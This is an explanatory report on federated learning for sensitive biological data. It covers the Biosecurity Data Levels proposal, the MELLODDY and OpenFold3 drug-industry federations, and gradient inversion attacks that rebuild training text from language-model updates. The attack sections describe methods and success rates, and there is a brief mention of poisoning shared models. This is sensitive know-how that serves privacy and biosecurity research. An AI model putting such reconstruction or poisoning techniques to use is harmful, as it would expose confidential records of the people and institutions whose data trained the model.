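# Does federated architecture contain dual-use biological knowledge in AI systems?

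## What does federated learning keep in place, and what leaves each site?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners, without gathering the data in one place. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes into an updated model and sends it back, and the process repeats. The method began with mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They argued that phones hold photographs and typed text that would make good training data but are often too private to log in a data centre.

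Biomedicine has a similar problem. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) points out that a health condition may affect a great many patients while their records sit in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them. Some biological data could also help someone do serious harm. How much safety comes from keeping those records in place depends on what does leave each site.

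### How a model is trained

A trained model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A model may have thousands or billions of them.

Suppose a laboratory studies enzymes for laundry detergent and wants to predict, from an enzyme's sequence of amino acids, the temperature at which it stops working. Its records pair each sequence with a measured temperature. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights, so the first predictions are useless. The computer compares its predictions for a batch of records with the measured temperatures. For every weight, it then calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error, and how strongly. The gradient is the list of these directions and strengths. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch, often going through the whole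 dataset many times.

Training produces a set of weights whose values depend on the records, though the file contains no readable table of enzymes. Large neural networks sometimes retain particular records closely enough for an outsider to recover them, which researchers call memorisation. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, notes that researchers are unsure why this happens or whether effective models require it.

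### One federated round

Federated learning cuts this procedure into rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey with several dozen contributors, describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server picks the sites that will take part.
2. Those sites download the current shared model and a program for training it.
3. Each site trains the model on its own records, and so ends up with slightly different weights from every other site.
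4. The sites send back their updates, and the server combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The server in this role is the aggregator. Its usual way of combining updates is a weighted average, in which each site counts in proportion to the number of records it trained on. If site *k* has $n_k$ records out of $n$ in total, and local training leaves it with weights $w^k$, the new shared model is

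$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k$$

In a hypothetical federation, three enzyme laboratories hold 100, 300 and 600 records. After local training, one of the model's weights is 0.2 in the smallest laboratory, 0.4 in the middle one and 0.5 in the largest. The aggregator computes (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.44. A plain average would be about 0.37; the result is higher because the largest laboratory supplies 60% of the records. The aggregator repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

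The laboratories could instead send the change in the weight rather than its new value. If the shared model started the round at 0.3, the changes are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, their weighted average is +0.14, and the new value is again 0.44. Anyone who has the starting model can convert between the two forms by adding or subtracting the starting value, so neither form hides more than the other.

Each laboratory also discloses the size of its dataset, because the aggregator needs the record counts. Every laboratory then receives the average, which gives it some information about the others. With only two sites, a site that knows its own value, the average and the record counts can work out its partner's value exactly.

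McMahan's group tested whether averaging two neural networks produces a useful one. They trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, the averaged network was far worse than either original. When they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either original. This is why each round of federated learning starts with every site receiving the same model.

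The amount of training a site does between messages depends on the scheme. In the simplest one, each site computes a single gradient over its data and sends it, which takes many rounds. McMahan and colleagues let each site take many training steps before sending an update, and this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Such an update combines the results of many small steps instead of directly showing the result of one, which affects attempts to reconstruct a site's records from it.

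In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three independent health systems and tested them on 12 clinical prediction tasks. The federated models came close to the performance of models trained on the pooled records, and most of the gain came within 5 to 10 rounds. Hospitals with little data of their own benefited most from joint training.

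### What goes out, and who can read it

The 2019 survey by Avent and colleagues defined federated learning as keeping raw data at each site and sending out only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation." Even under this strict definition, each site sends out information in every round, and in practice it sends more than these updates.

| What leaves | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
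| Model update | Every round | The aggregator, unless encryption hides the individual updates |
| Record count | Usually with the update | The aggregator |
| Summary statistics, such as means and variances | Before or during training | The aggregator, and often the other sites |
| Answers to queries | On request | The analyst who asked |
| The shared model, which carries every site's contribution | After every round | All participating sites and the engineers in charge |
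| The finished model | At the end | The participants and anyone they release it to |

Model updates may expose private information, although people often assume they are harmless because they look like long lists of decimals. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that under ordinary averaging, the aggregator receives each participant's update individually and could try to extract private information from it. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the aggregator only the sum of the updates, so it cannot inspect any one participant's.

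An update can never contain more information than the records it is computed from, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But they also gave a counterexample. If a model has a separate weight for every word in the dictionary, only the words a person has typed produce a non-zero gradient, so the update reveals which words that person has typed. They considered a sum of many gradients from a denser network harder to attack, though attacks would still be possible. They also acknowledged that participants must place some trust in the server.

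Sites share summary statistics because they have to agree on units and definitions before they can train together. *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) covers the common cases, nearly all of which reduce to sums. To get an overall mean, each site adds up its own values, the server adds the subtotals, and the result is divided by the total number of records. Genetic studies use the same method to find which version of a gene variant is rarer, because a variant that is rare in one hospital's patients may be common across the whole group. According to the review, more complex operations may reveal more to the server.

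Besides model updates, sites can send artificial records that imitate the real ones, or their local model's predictions on a shared set of examples (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning*). Predictions are small and do not expose the local weights, but the resulting model may perform worse when the sites' data differ a lot. Artificial records that preserve more of the original data produce a better model but increase the risk to privacy.

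### A few institutions, or millions of phones

Almost all writing on federated learning concerns one of two settings. Avent's survey calls them cross-silo, in which perhaps 2 to 100 organisations work together, and cross-device, in which up to ten billion phones or other devices may take part.

When federated learning runs on phones, the server might pick between 50 and 5,000 devices for each round and run 500 to 10,000 rounds over several days. Phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and the designers assume that at least 5% will drop out of each round. Most phones contribute to a given model at most once. Institutions are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and in the usual arrangement all of them join every round. Malpetti and colleagues place nearly all bioinformatics projects in the institutional group.

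Privacy is in some ways harder to protect when a few laboratories train a model together than when many phones do. A phone's single update is added to thousands of others, whereas a laboratory sends one of only a handful of updates, round after round, and everyone knows which laboratory sent it. But a few laboratories can sign contracts, inspect one another's security and keep logs, which isn't possible with the owners of millions of phones.

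Institutions usually hold the same kind of measurement on different samples. Sometimes, though, one site has genetic data and another has protein data on the same patients, a split that is rare among phones. The sites then exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of finished updates.

Federated learning on phones has recently moved away from the original rule that raw data must stay on the device. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper, proposed a new definition that drops this rule and instead requires that owners keep control over their data and over which computations may use them. Google then built a system along those lines, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones now encrypt their training data and upload them to servers whose hardware will decrypt them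 only for programs that Google has published in advance. With the old system, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

This design may well protect users better, but a project can now be called "federated learning" even if records leave the site that held them. Anyone who hears that a project on sensitive biology is federated therefore has to ask which version it uses.

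### Doing without the server, and asking questions instead of training

Some designs remove the aggregator. In decentralised training, each site sends its weights directly to a few neighbours, averages what it receives with its own, trains a little more and repeats. There is no single shared model during training, but the separate copies can gradually converge. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, list two advantages of having no central machine: there is no single point of failure, and no one party that everybody has to trust. Training is usually slower, though. Each site's updates still go to other participants, so a curious neighbour, rather than a curious server, could inspect them. Somebody also still has to choose the model and set up the task. Malpetti's review reports no known bioinformatics application that used a serverless layout.

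Federated analytics also uses a central server but trains no model. An analyst sends a question to all the sites, each site computes an answer from its own records, and the analyst receives only the combined result, such as the number of samples that passed some threshold or the average of some measurement. In a trusted research environment, by contrast, approved users work with the data inside a controlled facility, and staff check what they take away. A combined answer reveals far less than a model does, although a long enough series of narrow questions can reveal a good deal.

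### Biological AI models and dual-use data

The enzyme predictor in the example above is a small biological AI model. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) defines such models as those trained on substantial quantities of biological data or able to manipulate such data in a meaningful way. The data may be genetic sequences, protein sequences and structures, or images. A general chatbot trained on some biology textbooks is different, though people increasingly use the two together. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), uses the broader term "AI-enabled biological tools", which also covers specialised analysis software and parts of automated laboratory workflows. Its examples of the benefits include a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave and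 pointed to a possible treatment.

Pannu's group borrow the idea of dual use from the oversight of laboratory research, where US policy singles out work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a broad scale. Dual-use biological data is useful for medicine and public health but could also help someone cause serious harm. Very little data fits this definition. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue for controls but would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted, because open access speeds up science and lets researchers check one another's work.

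Researchers disagree about how to recognise the remainder. Older biosecurity rules rely on lists of named organisms. Pannu's group think lists work well for controlling physical samples but poorly for judging AI, because a list cannot anticipate new risks and may lead people to ignore whatever is not on it. They would ask what a model enables its user to do. Bloomfield's group apply the same reasoning to training data, because the kind of data a model trains on is closely tied to what it can do afterwards.

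### Three things one might want to contain

"Keeping the data safe" can mean at least three different things, and a federated design treats them very differently.

The records are one thing to contain. In the enzyme example, each record is a sequence with its measured temperature, and containment fails if an outsider obtains a record or a close approximation of it.

Someone can learn facts about a dataset without rebuilding any record in it, such as how many records a laboratory has, which enzyme families it concentrates on, and whether it has measured a particular enzyme. Disclosing these facts may do more damage than disclosing the records. A competitor who learns that a laboratory has been measuring a single enzyme family for two years knows roughly what product is coming, and a person's presence in a dataset of patients with a certain illness reveals the illness. In sensitive biology,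 what an institution has chosen to study may itself be confidential.

The trained model's capability is what it can predict or design, whether or not it can repeat its training records. The enzyme model, for example, can estimate the working temperature of an enzyme that none of the three laboratories has measured. It can do this without leaking any training records. The laboratories trained the model to have this ability and would consider the training a failure without it.

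Privacy engineers work mainly on protecting the records and the facts. NIST's series of explainers separates input privacy, which hides the updates during training, from output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals about its data. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record or one site can change the output. Even perfect input and output privacy would still leave a working model. That is the goal with hospital records, where better predictions of which patients will deteriorate are welcome, but with dual-use data the working model may itself be the concern.

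### Who might go after them

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly, but whoever controls it stores what it receives and studies it later. Daly and colleagues explained in 2024 that this fits a real situation, in which an intruder can read the data on a server but cannot install new code there.

A malicious server departs from the protocol to learn more about the sites' data. For instance, it can alter the messages it sends so that the sites' replies reveal more than they otherwise would. Defences that assume the server follows the protocol may not hold here, so anyone making a privacy claim has to say which kind of server they assume.

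Participants can be dishonest too. A merely curious participant can examine the shared model in each round it joins, so if every institution joins every round, it sees every version. Li and colleagues point out that several curious participants learn more by sharing what they find than each would alone. A participant can also tamper with the model by training on corrupted records or sending a false update. This is known as poisoning, and its aim is usually to change how the model behaves. Malpetti's group advise a consortium to treat inside and outside threats as equally serious and to design the system as though no party were trustworthy.

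The last adversary is the user of the finished model, who may have had nothing to do with the training. Some users can only send questions and read the replies. Others hold the weights, which lets them study the model much more closely. Avent and colleagues note that a model released to phones has both kinds of users. Extracting records or facts from a finished model takes skill and effort, and often fails, but using its capability only requires running the model for its intended purpose. Preventing that requires controlling who receives the model, and the federated round described above gives every participant a copy.

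## Who proposes federation for sensitive biological data, and what do they claim?

Biosecurity researchers are interested in federated learning for biology because they fear that certain data about pathogens could help someone start an epidemic, while drug companies fear that competitors will find out which molecules they are working on. The drug companies have built large federated models and published some results. The main biosecurity proposal covers federated learning in one short paragraph and one table entry, and the table entry is easy to misread.

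### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much training on the data would be expected to add to a model's dangerous abilities. Despite the similar name, BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, and data from a high-security laboratory would not automatically get a high BDL. The rules would cover only newly created data. The group would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing helps public health most.

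Each level has its own access rule and adds technical controls to those of the level below:

| Level | Data, in general terms | Access rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | Data that teach a model the general patterns of viral genomes and proteins | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, anomaly detection |
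| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, anomaly detection across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use | Trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural strains | Screening in advance | Provenance records, facial recognition, federated learning across institutions |

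Bloomfield's group want data providers to watch how people use their archives, including how often a user logs in, from which country, and whether someone's downloads surge in the week before they leave their job. In the text of the paper, they suggest that several institutions use federated learning to train a model that spots this kind of behaviour, or one that scores the risk of a proposed analysis. This differs from using it to train biological models on the most dangerous data, which the last row alone might suggest.

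Suppose six archives hold BDL-4 data and each has seen two or three suspicious downloads in its history. No single archive has enough cases to train a useful detector. If they train one together, it can learn from about 15 cases without any archive showing its logs to the others. The detector would contain no information about viruses, so a stolen copy might help a thief avoid detection but would not help anyone design a pathogen. A risk-scoring model would contain more biological information, since one factor the group lists for such scores is how closely a sequence resembles a controlled one.

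Bloomfield and colleagues report no trial of any part of the framework, which they describe as preliminary. They say that federated learning across organisations would need mutual trust, compatible computer systems and agreed oversight policies.

For training biological models on the most sensitive data, they rely on trusted research environments and would bar the export of model weights from them after training on high-hazard material. An ordinary federated round, by contrast, sends the weights to every site. Their table lists federated learning among the controls that go with a trusted research environment, but the paper doesn't describe several such environments jointly training a pathogen model, or explain how that would fit with the ban on exporting weights.

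### MELLODDY: ten competitors and one model

Ten drug companies tried federated learning on a large scale in MELLODDY, a European public-private project that ran from 2019 to 2022 and also included universities and technology firms. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's platform as the first of industrial scale to train a federated model for drug discovery.

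The records came from decades of early-stage laboratory tests, called assays. A typical record gives a small molecule and the concentration at which it affects a particular protein. A model that predicts such results helps chemists decide which molecules to make and test. In a table with a row for every molecule and a column for every assay, far less than 1% of the cells contain a measurement.

The companies contributed about 100 million measurements for the main prediction tasks, covering some 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 assays. They added about 2 billion cruder measurements from mass screening. A later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, gives a total of more than 2.6 billion.

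The companies treat these data as trade secrets because patents do not yet protect most of the molecules. They agreed to train together only if no company could access another's dataset or infer what was in it. The second condition covers facts about a dataset as well as its records. For example, *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, another paper from the project, explains that the partners could not compute how similar one company's molecules were to another's, because the answer is itself sensitive.

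Each company therefore prepared its data on its own premises with shared software. The software turned each molecule into a fingerprint, a long list of numbers recording which chemical fragments the molecule contains. The companies then removed the original structures and the names of the assays and their targets. The training platform identified each assay only by a column number, and only the company that owned the assay could look up what the number meant.

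Fingerprints offer limited protection. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, a privacy study linked to the project, that an attacker could turn a fingerprint back into the molecule, because other researchers had already done so with reasonable accuracy.

#### A shared trunk and private heads

The companies did not share the whole model. In its simplest form the model had two layers, which its designers called the trunk and the head:

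$$h = \sigma(W_0\, x), \qquad \hat{y}_n = W_n\, h$$

Here $x$ is a molecule's fingerprint, and $W_0$ holds the weights of the trunk, which all ten companies trained together. $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and $h$ is the resulting summary of the molecule. Each company $n$ also had its own head, which it did not share, with weights $W_n$ that turned the summary into predictions $\hat{y}_n$ for that company's assays. A company could therefore use what the trunk had learned about chemistry from the others' data without telling them which biological targets it was pursuing.

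The trunk was still large. In an example from Pejo and colleagues, a fingerprint with 32,000 entries and a trunk with 6,000 units produce 192 million weights, and every company sends and receives that many numbers in every round. Each company computed a gradient on one batch of its records and sent it without first taking many training steps. The platform combined the gradients by secure aggregation.

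The platform also let companies share a head for assays they had in common, such as standard safety tests bought from the same outside laboratories.

#### How much the companies gained

All ten companies got somewhat better models. The 2026 review reports the gains as improvements in "proximity to perfection", which means the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the new model closes:

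$$\frac{\text{federated score} - \text{own score}}{1 - \text{own score}}$$

The companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at separating active from inactive molecules, where 1 is perfect. Federated training closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score, which would raise a score of 0.70 to 0.712. The companies' models scored lower, between 0.3 and 0.4, at predicting the exact strength of an effect, and federated training closed 2% of the gap, which would raise a score of 0.35 to 0.363. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12%.

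These figures compare the federated model with what each company could do alone. Comparing it with a model trained on pooled data would have required the pooling that the companies refused. The gains are small for an effort of this size, but even a small improvement may be worth a lot to a company that screens millions of molecules.

#### What the partners could learn about one another

The project's researchers also attacked their own design. They first listed who might want to learn something and how that would harm the victim. They rated it most severe for one company to discover that another is working on a particular compound, because that could expose the victim's business strategy.

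They then focused on membership inference, which here means testing whether a given compound was in the training data. Both papers justify this focus by arguing that an attacker who cannot learn even this single yes-or-no fact will probably fail to extract more. However, a successful membership attack proves only that information leaks, not that anyone could rebuild the records.

With access to a single company's update, the attack identified members with more than 90% accuracy, according to Oldenhof and colleagues. How much this would help a competitor depends on what the competitor already suspects. If a competitor tests 10,000 molecules, of which 100 are in the data, an attack that errs on 10% of members and 10% of non-members would correctly flag 90 molecules and wrongly flag 990. But if the competitor already thinks there is an even chance that a rival has one specific molecule, a positive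 result raises that chance to 90%.

Secure aggregation removes the most direct route, because nobody sees any individual company's update. A participant can still run the test on the combined update or the trunk. If the test succeeds, the participant learns that another company has the compound, but not which one.

That protection holds only if the same companies take part in every round. Pejo and colleagues showed that when a company joins or leaves during training, the change in the shared model can let an attacker link a compound to that company. Differential privacy would prevent this, but in their tests it worsened the predictions more than they considered tolerable. Less formal measures, such as setting a threshold on the model's weights, reduced the leakage without hurting the predictions much, though nobody can prove that they will stop a better attack.

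The analysis also left out some adversaries. Pejo's group assumed that every participant follows the protocol, reasoning that a company that corrupted the training would damage its own model more than its rivals'. They also assumed that the platform's code had passed an audit, and they excluded outsiders such as hackers and the cloud provider. These assumptions are reasonable for ten well-known companies under contract to one another, but weaker for a larger or less familiar membership.

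### The Federated OpenFold3 Initiative

The best-known recent project uses a different kind of data. OpenFold3, a model that Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University helped develop, predicts the combined three-dimensional shape of a protein and a molecule attached to it. This helps drug designers work out how a candidate drug sits in its target.

Such models learn mainly from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* notes that only about 10,600 of the archive's more than 240,000 structures contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more such structures in their own files. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson agreed to train OpenFold3 on theirs, and Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined them in October 2025. Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025) covered the expansion,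 though the companies did not actually pool their data.

Apheris, a Berlin company that sells federated-learning software, ran the project and wrote most of the public accounts of it. It has a commercial interest in a good result. It also stresses that it is neutral between the members because it develops no drugs.

#### How the training ran

The companies held 20,167 private structures between them, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. They took a version of OpenFold3 that its developers had trained and continued training it on these structures (fine-tuning). Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes almost a month of continuous training on 80 high-end processors, 16 for each company. The work took less than ten weeks from the first federated run to the finished model.

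Engineers at the five companies first had to agree on common file formats and quality standards without seeing one another's structures. They also agreed on a blind method for splitting each dataset into training and test portions, so that structures in one company's test set would not appear in another's training data. Each site took ten training steps before sending an update of about two gigabytes. The aggregator waited for all five updates, so the slowest site determined how long each round took. Apheris calculates that a delay of 24 seconds per round adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

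Each update in this procedure combines ten training steps, whereas each MELLODDY update came from a single batch. Combining steps probably makes it harder to learn about individual records from one update, but Apheris does not report measuring the difference.

#### What Apheris reports about performance

Apheris tested the model on 1,056 private structures that the five companies had held back. The first column below gives the share of predictions that reproduced the contact between protein and molecule well. The second gives the share that placed the molecule within two ångströms of its measured position, roughly the size of an atom.

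| Model | Good contact | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the federated training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The first and last rows come from Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data*, and the middle row from its *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*. The federated model beat the strongest public model by 10 or 11 percentage points, depending on which figure on the company's network page one uses. It also did better than any model fine-tuned on one company's structures alone. That comparison matters most for the case for federation, because it suggests that the companies gained from one another's data as well as their own.

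These gains look much larger than MELLODDY's, but the numbers are not comparable because the two projects measured different things on different tasks. Outsiders cannot check the OpenFold3 figures because the test structures are private. Those structures also come from the same five companies as the training data, so the test measures how well the model handles the members' own kind of problem. The members care about this, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

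#### What Apheris reports about leakage

Apheris states that its network's models are "attack-tested" and that this testing confirms they do not leak sensitive information or let anyone reverse-engineer the private data. The page does not name the attacks, give their success rates or identify who ran the tests. The engineering account says only that the updates were combined in a "privacy-preserving manner", without naming the technique. Neither page contains a leakage test that an outsider could examine.

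The claim may be true, but MELLODDY's researchers found considerable leakage in a system they had also designed to protect trade secrets. They could say how far their defences reduced the leakage only because they had measured it, and users of the OpenFold3 model have no comparable figure.

The participating companies own the finished weights. The tool will not be open to academics, according to a summary of a *Nature* article that Apheris repeats on its page about AlphaFold's data shortage.

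#### Other drug-industry federations

The network now has nine member companies. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have begun a second project to train a model that predicts how tightly small molecules bind to their targets.

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, a platform on which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models if they let Lilly train the models on their data. In a pilot called FAITE, five companies are testing federated training on antibodies and other biological drugs, where results are hard to combine because laboratories run their experiments differently.

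### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

An interviewee told Drug Discovery Online (2025), in a discussion of OpenFold3, that the companies are cautious because "data is gold in drug discovery". A drug company loses if a rival learns what is in its dataset, but it also benefits from making the shared model as capable as possible. The project aims to spread that capability among its members.

Someone trying to prevent the misuse of pathogen data would worry about what the trained model can do. If five laboratories trained a model on dangerous data and it worked as well as the federated OpenFold3, a drug executive would consider it a success, but a biosecurity official might be concerned that each laboratory now had a hazardous model.

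The two aims also call for different protections. In MELLODDY, secure aggregation protected companies by hiding whose compound had shown up in the model. This removes much of the harm of leaking a trade secret, since a rival who learns only that one of nine other companies has tested a molecule knows little about any of them. But a leaked fact that a certain variant is dangerous would be just as useful to a malicious person without the laboratory's name.

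The MELLODDY researchers could also argue that no partner would sabotage the training, because every partner wanted a good model. A participant with harmful aims might have other reasons to interfere, or might leave with its copy of the model.

The drug companies do keep their model's capability contained, since only the members have the OpenFold3 weights, but this restriction comes from the contract that gives the members ownership. The five companies could have signed the same contract if they had pooled their data in one place, and federated learning would not stop them from publishing the weights.

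None of these projects claims that federated learning keeps hazardous biological knowledge contained. That claim would be especially hard for Bloomfield and colleagues to make, because their data levels assume that a model's abilities come from its training data, wherever those data are stored. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, instead recommends that developers check where their training data came from, classify the data by risk and leave out sensitive material such as restricted pathogen sequences. It also recommends controlling access to the models and monitoring their use, because a biological model cannot recognize its user's intentions or refuse a request.

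## Can training records be rebuilt from shared model updates?

Researchers can sometimes rebuild training records from shared model updates. They have used the update from a single site to rebuild small photographs or whole batches of sentences, in some cases word for word, a technique called gradient inversion. They disagree about how often it would work against a real project, and much seems to depend on the type of data.

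### Why an update carries information about the records

A site computes its update from its records and the current model. The aggregator sent out the model, so the records are the only input it doesn't know.

Suppose a laboratory uses a very simple model that multiplies each of three enzyme measurements by a weight and adds the results to predict a temperature. The gradient for each weight is the prediction error multiplied by the matching measurement. If an enzyme's measurements are 3, 2 and 5 and the prediction is 10 degrees too high, the gradient is 30, 20 and 50. These numbers are in the same proportions as the measurements, so a laboratory that sends the gradient for one enzyme has sent a scaled copy of the measurements in that enzyme's record.

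Suppose a second enzyme has measurements 1, 4 and 2, and the prediction for it is 5 degrees too low. Its gradient is −5, −20 and −10, and averaging this with the first enzyme's gradient gives 12.5, 0 and 20. This average resembles neither enzyme's measurements, and many other pairs of enzymes would give the same average.

Real models are much larger, which weakens this protection. A model with millions of weights gives the aggregator millions of averages, many of which combine the same few records in different proportions. With enough different averages, perhaps only one set of records fits them all.

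Training records are harder to rebuild from updates computed on larger batches. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that for images, the upper limit on reconstruction error rises with the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times larger has a limit 10 times higher. The proof assumes that the function the attacker minimizes is bowl-shaped with one lowest point, which is rarely true of neural networks, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily raise the actual error. But the group's experiments also suggested that larger batches make reconstruction harder.

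Records are also harder to rebuild when a site takes many local training steps, because its weights change after each step and the later gradients come from versions of the model that the aggregator never sees. Guo's group found that several local steps were enough to resist the image attacks that need no outside help. They also found that images were harder to rebuild from a well-trained model, because its gradients for different images are more alike.

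Averaging updates over many sites dilutes each record's contribution further, but this protects records only from those who see just the average, as the other participants usually do. An aggregator that receives each site's update separately can try to rebuild records from one update at a time, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

### From small pictures to whole batches of text

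In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues trace these attacks to 2019, when Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that gradients could reveal training data. The three published code that worked on fairly simple image networks such as LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits. Within a year another group had rebuilt higher-resolution images from deeper networks.

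Huang, Gupta and colleagues soon raised doubts in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), which found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions about the training set-up and became much weaker without them. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues studied medical imaging in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022). Many networks in that field contain layers that rescale the data and keep running averages as they train. The published attacks were impractical when sites updated those averages, but the group built an attack that worked in that situation. According to Valadi's group, this attack relied heavily on prior knowledge of what medical images look like.

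For a while, text seemed safer than images. An attacker can reconstruct an image by adjusting its pixels in small steps, but there is no word halfway between "enzyme" and "protein". Early attacks on text recovered only rough versions of short passages from small batches.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) turned this obstacle into an advantage. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the server has that list. Under the right conditions, the gradient's mathematical structure lets an honest-but-curious server rule out the tokens that were not in the batch, without tampering with anything.

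The main condition for rebuilding the records is that the batch must contain fewer tokens than the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The small language model GPT-2 has a width of 768, and the larger LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096. One test batch of 32 sentences had 391 tokens. At that length, 64 sentences would have about 780 tokens, slightly too many for GPT-2, and 128 would have about 1,560, well within LLaMA-2's limit.

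The results on sentences from film reviews show the same pattern. The scores measure how many words the reconstruction shares with the original, and 100 is a complete match.

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The main result, almost exact recovery of 128 sentences, therefore comes from the wider model and from short sentences, typically 4 to 27 words long. Each batch of 128 took more than two hours. The attack did worse on BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once, because there were too many possible sentences to search. With eight sentences, it scored between 37 and 74, depending on the dataset.

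Local training did little to protect the text. When a site made ten passes over 16 sentences before sending its GPT-2 update, the attack still scored 95. The attack also worked at any stage of training, including on a model that had already trained on the same kind of text.

Petrov and colleagues did not need the per-word weights that McMahan's group had warned about. Larger language models also leaked more than smaller ones, because a wider model can mix more tokens before they become impossible to separate.

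#### Longer texts and larger batches

*SOMP* (Li and Li, March 2026) addresses cases in which the 2024 attack struggled. Li and Li tested their method on the language model GPT-J-6B, using full film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. With 16 reviews in a batch, their method scored 76.4 and the 2024 attack scored 31.6. On short sentences the gap was much smaller, about 90 against 85. They still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, and the leak persisted when sites trained for several local steps.

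The difficulty came more from mixing several long documents than from their length. The 2024 attack had already perfectly recovered single 512-token passages from court documents. Li and Li repeated their test in five languages and got weaker results in French and Italian as the batches grew, probably because the model splits words in those languages into more pieces.

A score of 76 still leaves many mistakes, and an attacker has no original to check against. Li and Li found that the older attack often merged similar reviews into fluent but incorrect text. Their own method uses a language model to favour fluent sentences, so fluency doesn't show that its output is correct.

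Rounding or adding noise to updates can also weaken these attacks. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of the 2024 attack's inventors, call its test for individual tokens brittle when the numbers in an update are rounded or noise is added for differential privacy. Mild rounding did not stop the 2024 attack, however, which scored above 99 on models that used 16-bit numbers. Neither the 2024 study nor Li and Li tested a complete differential-privacy system. Noise can also make the trained model worse. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) describe a persistent tension between hiding the records and training a good model.

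### Do the image attacks work on modern models?

Valadi and colleagues think the danger to images is much smaller than the early demonstrations implied. They assumed an honest-but-curious server that receives each site's update individually, and they chose conditions that favored the attacker. Every update came from a single training step, and all tests used one image per update except one with batches of 16 images and another with batches of two. The attacker already knew the images' labels. They also strengthened the existing attack so that a failure would be stronger evidence of low risk.

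| Model | Test | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, an older classifier, in two variants | Batches of 16 small images | Recognisable content from one variant, nothing meaningful from the other |
| Swin-T | One full-size photograph | Some coarse structure and colour |
| Swin-T | Two photographs | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T | One photograph | Weak traces of colour |
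| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | One photograph | Almost entirely noise |
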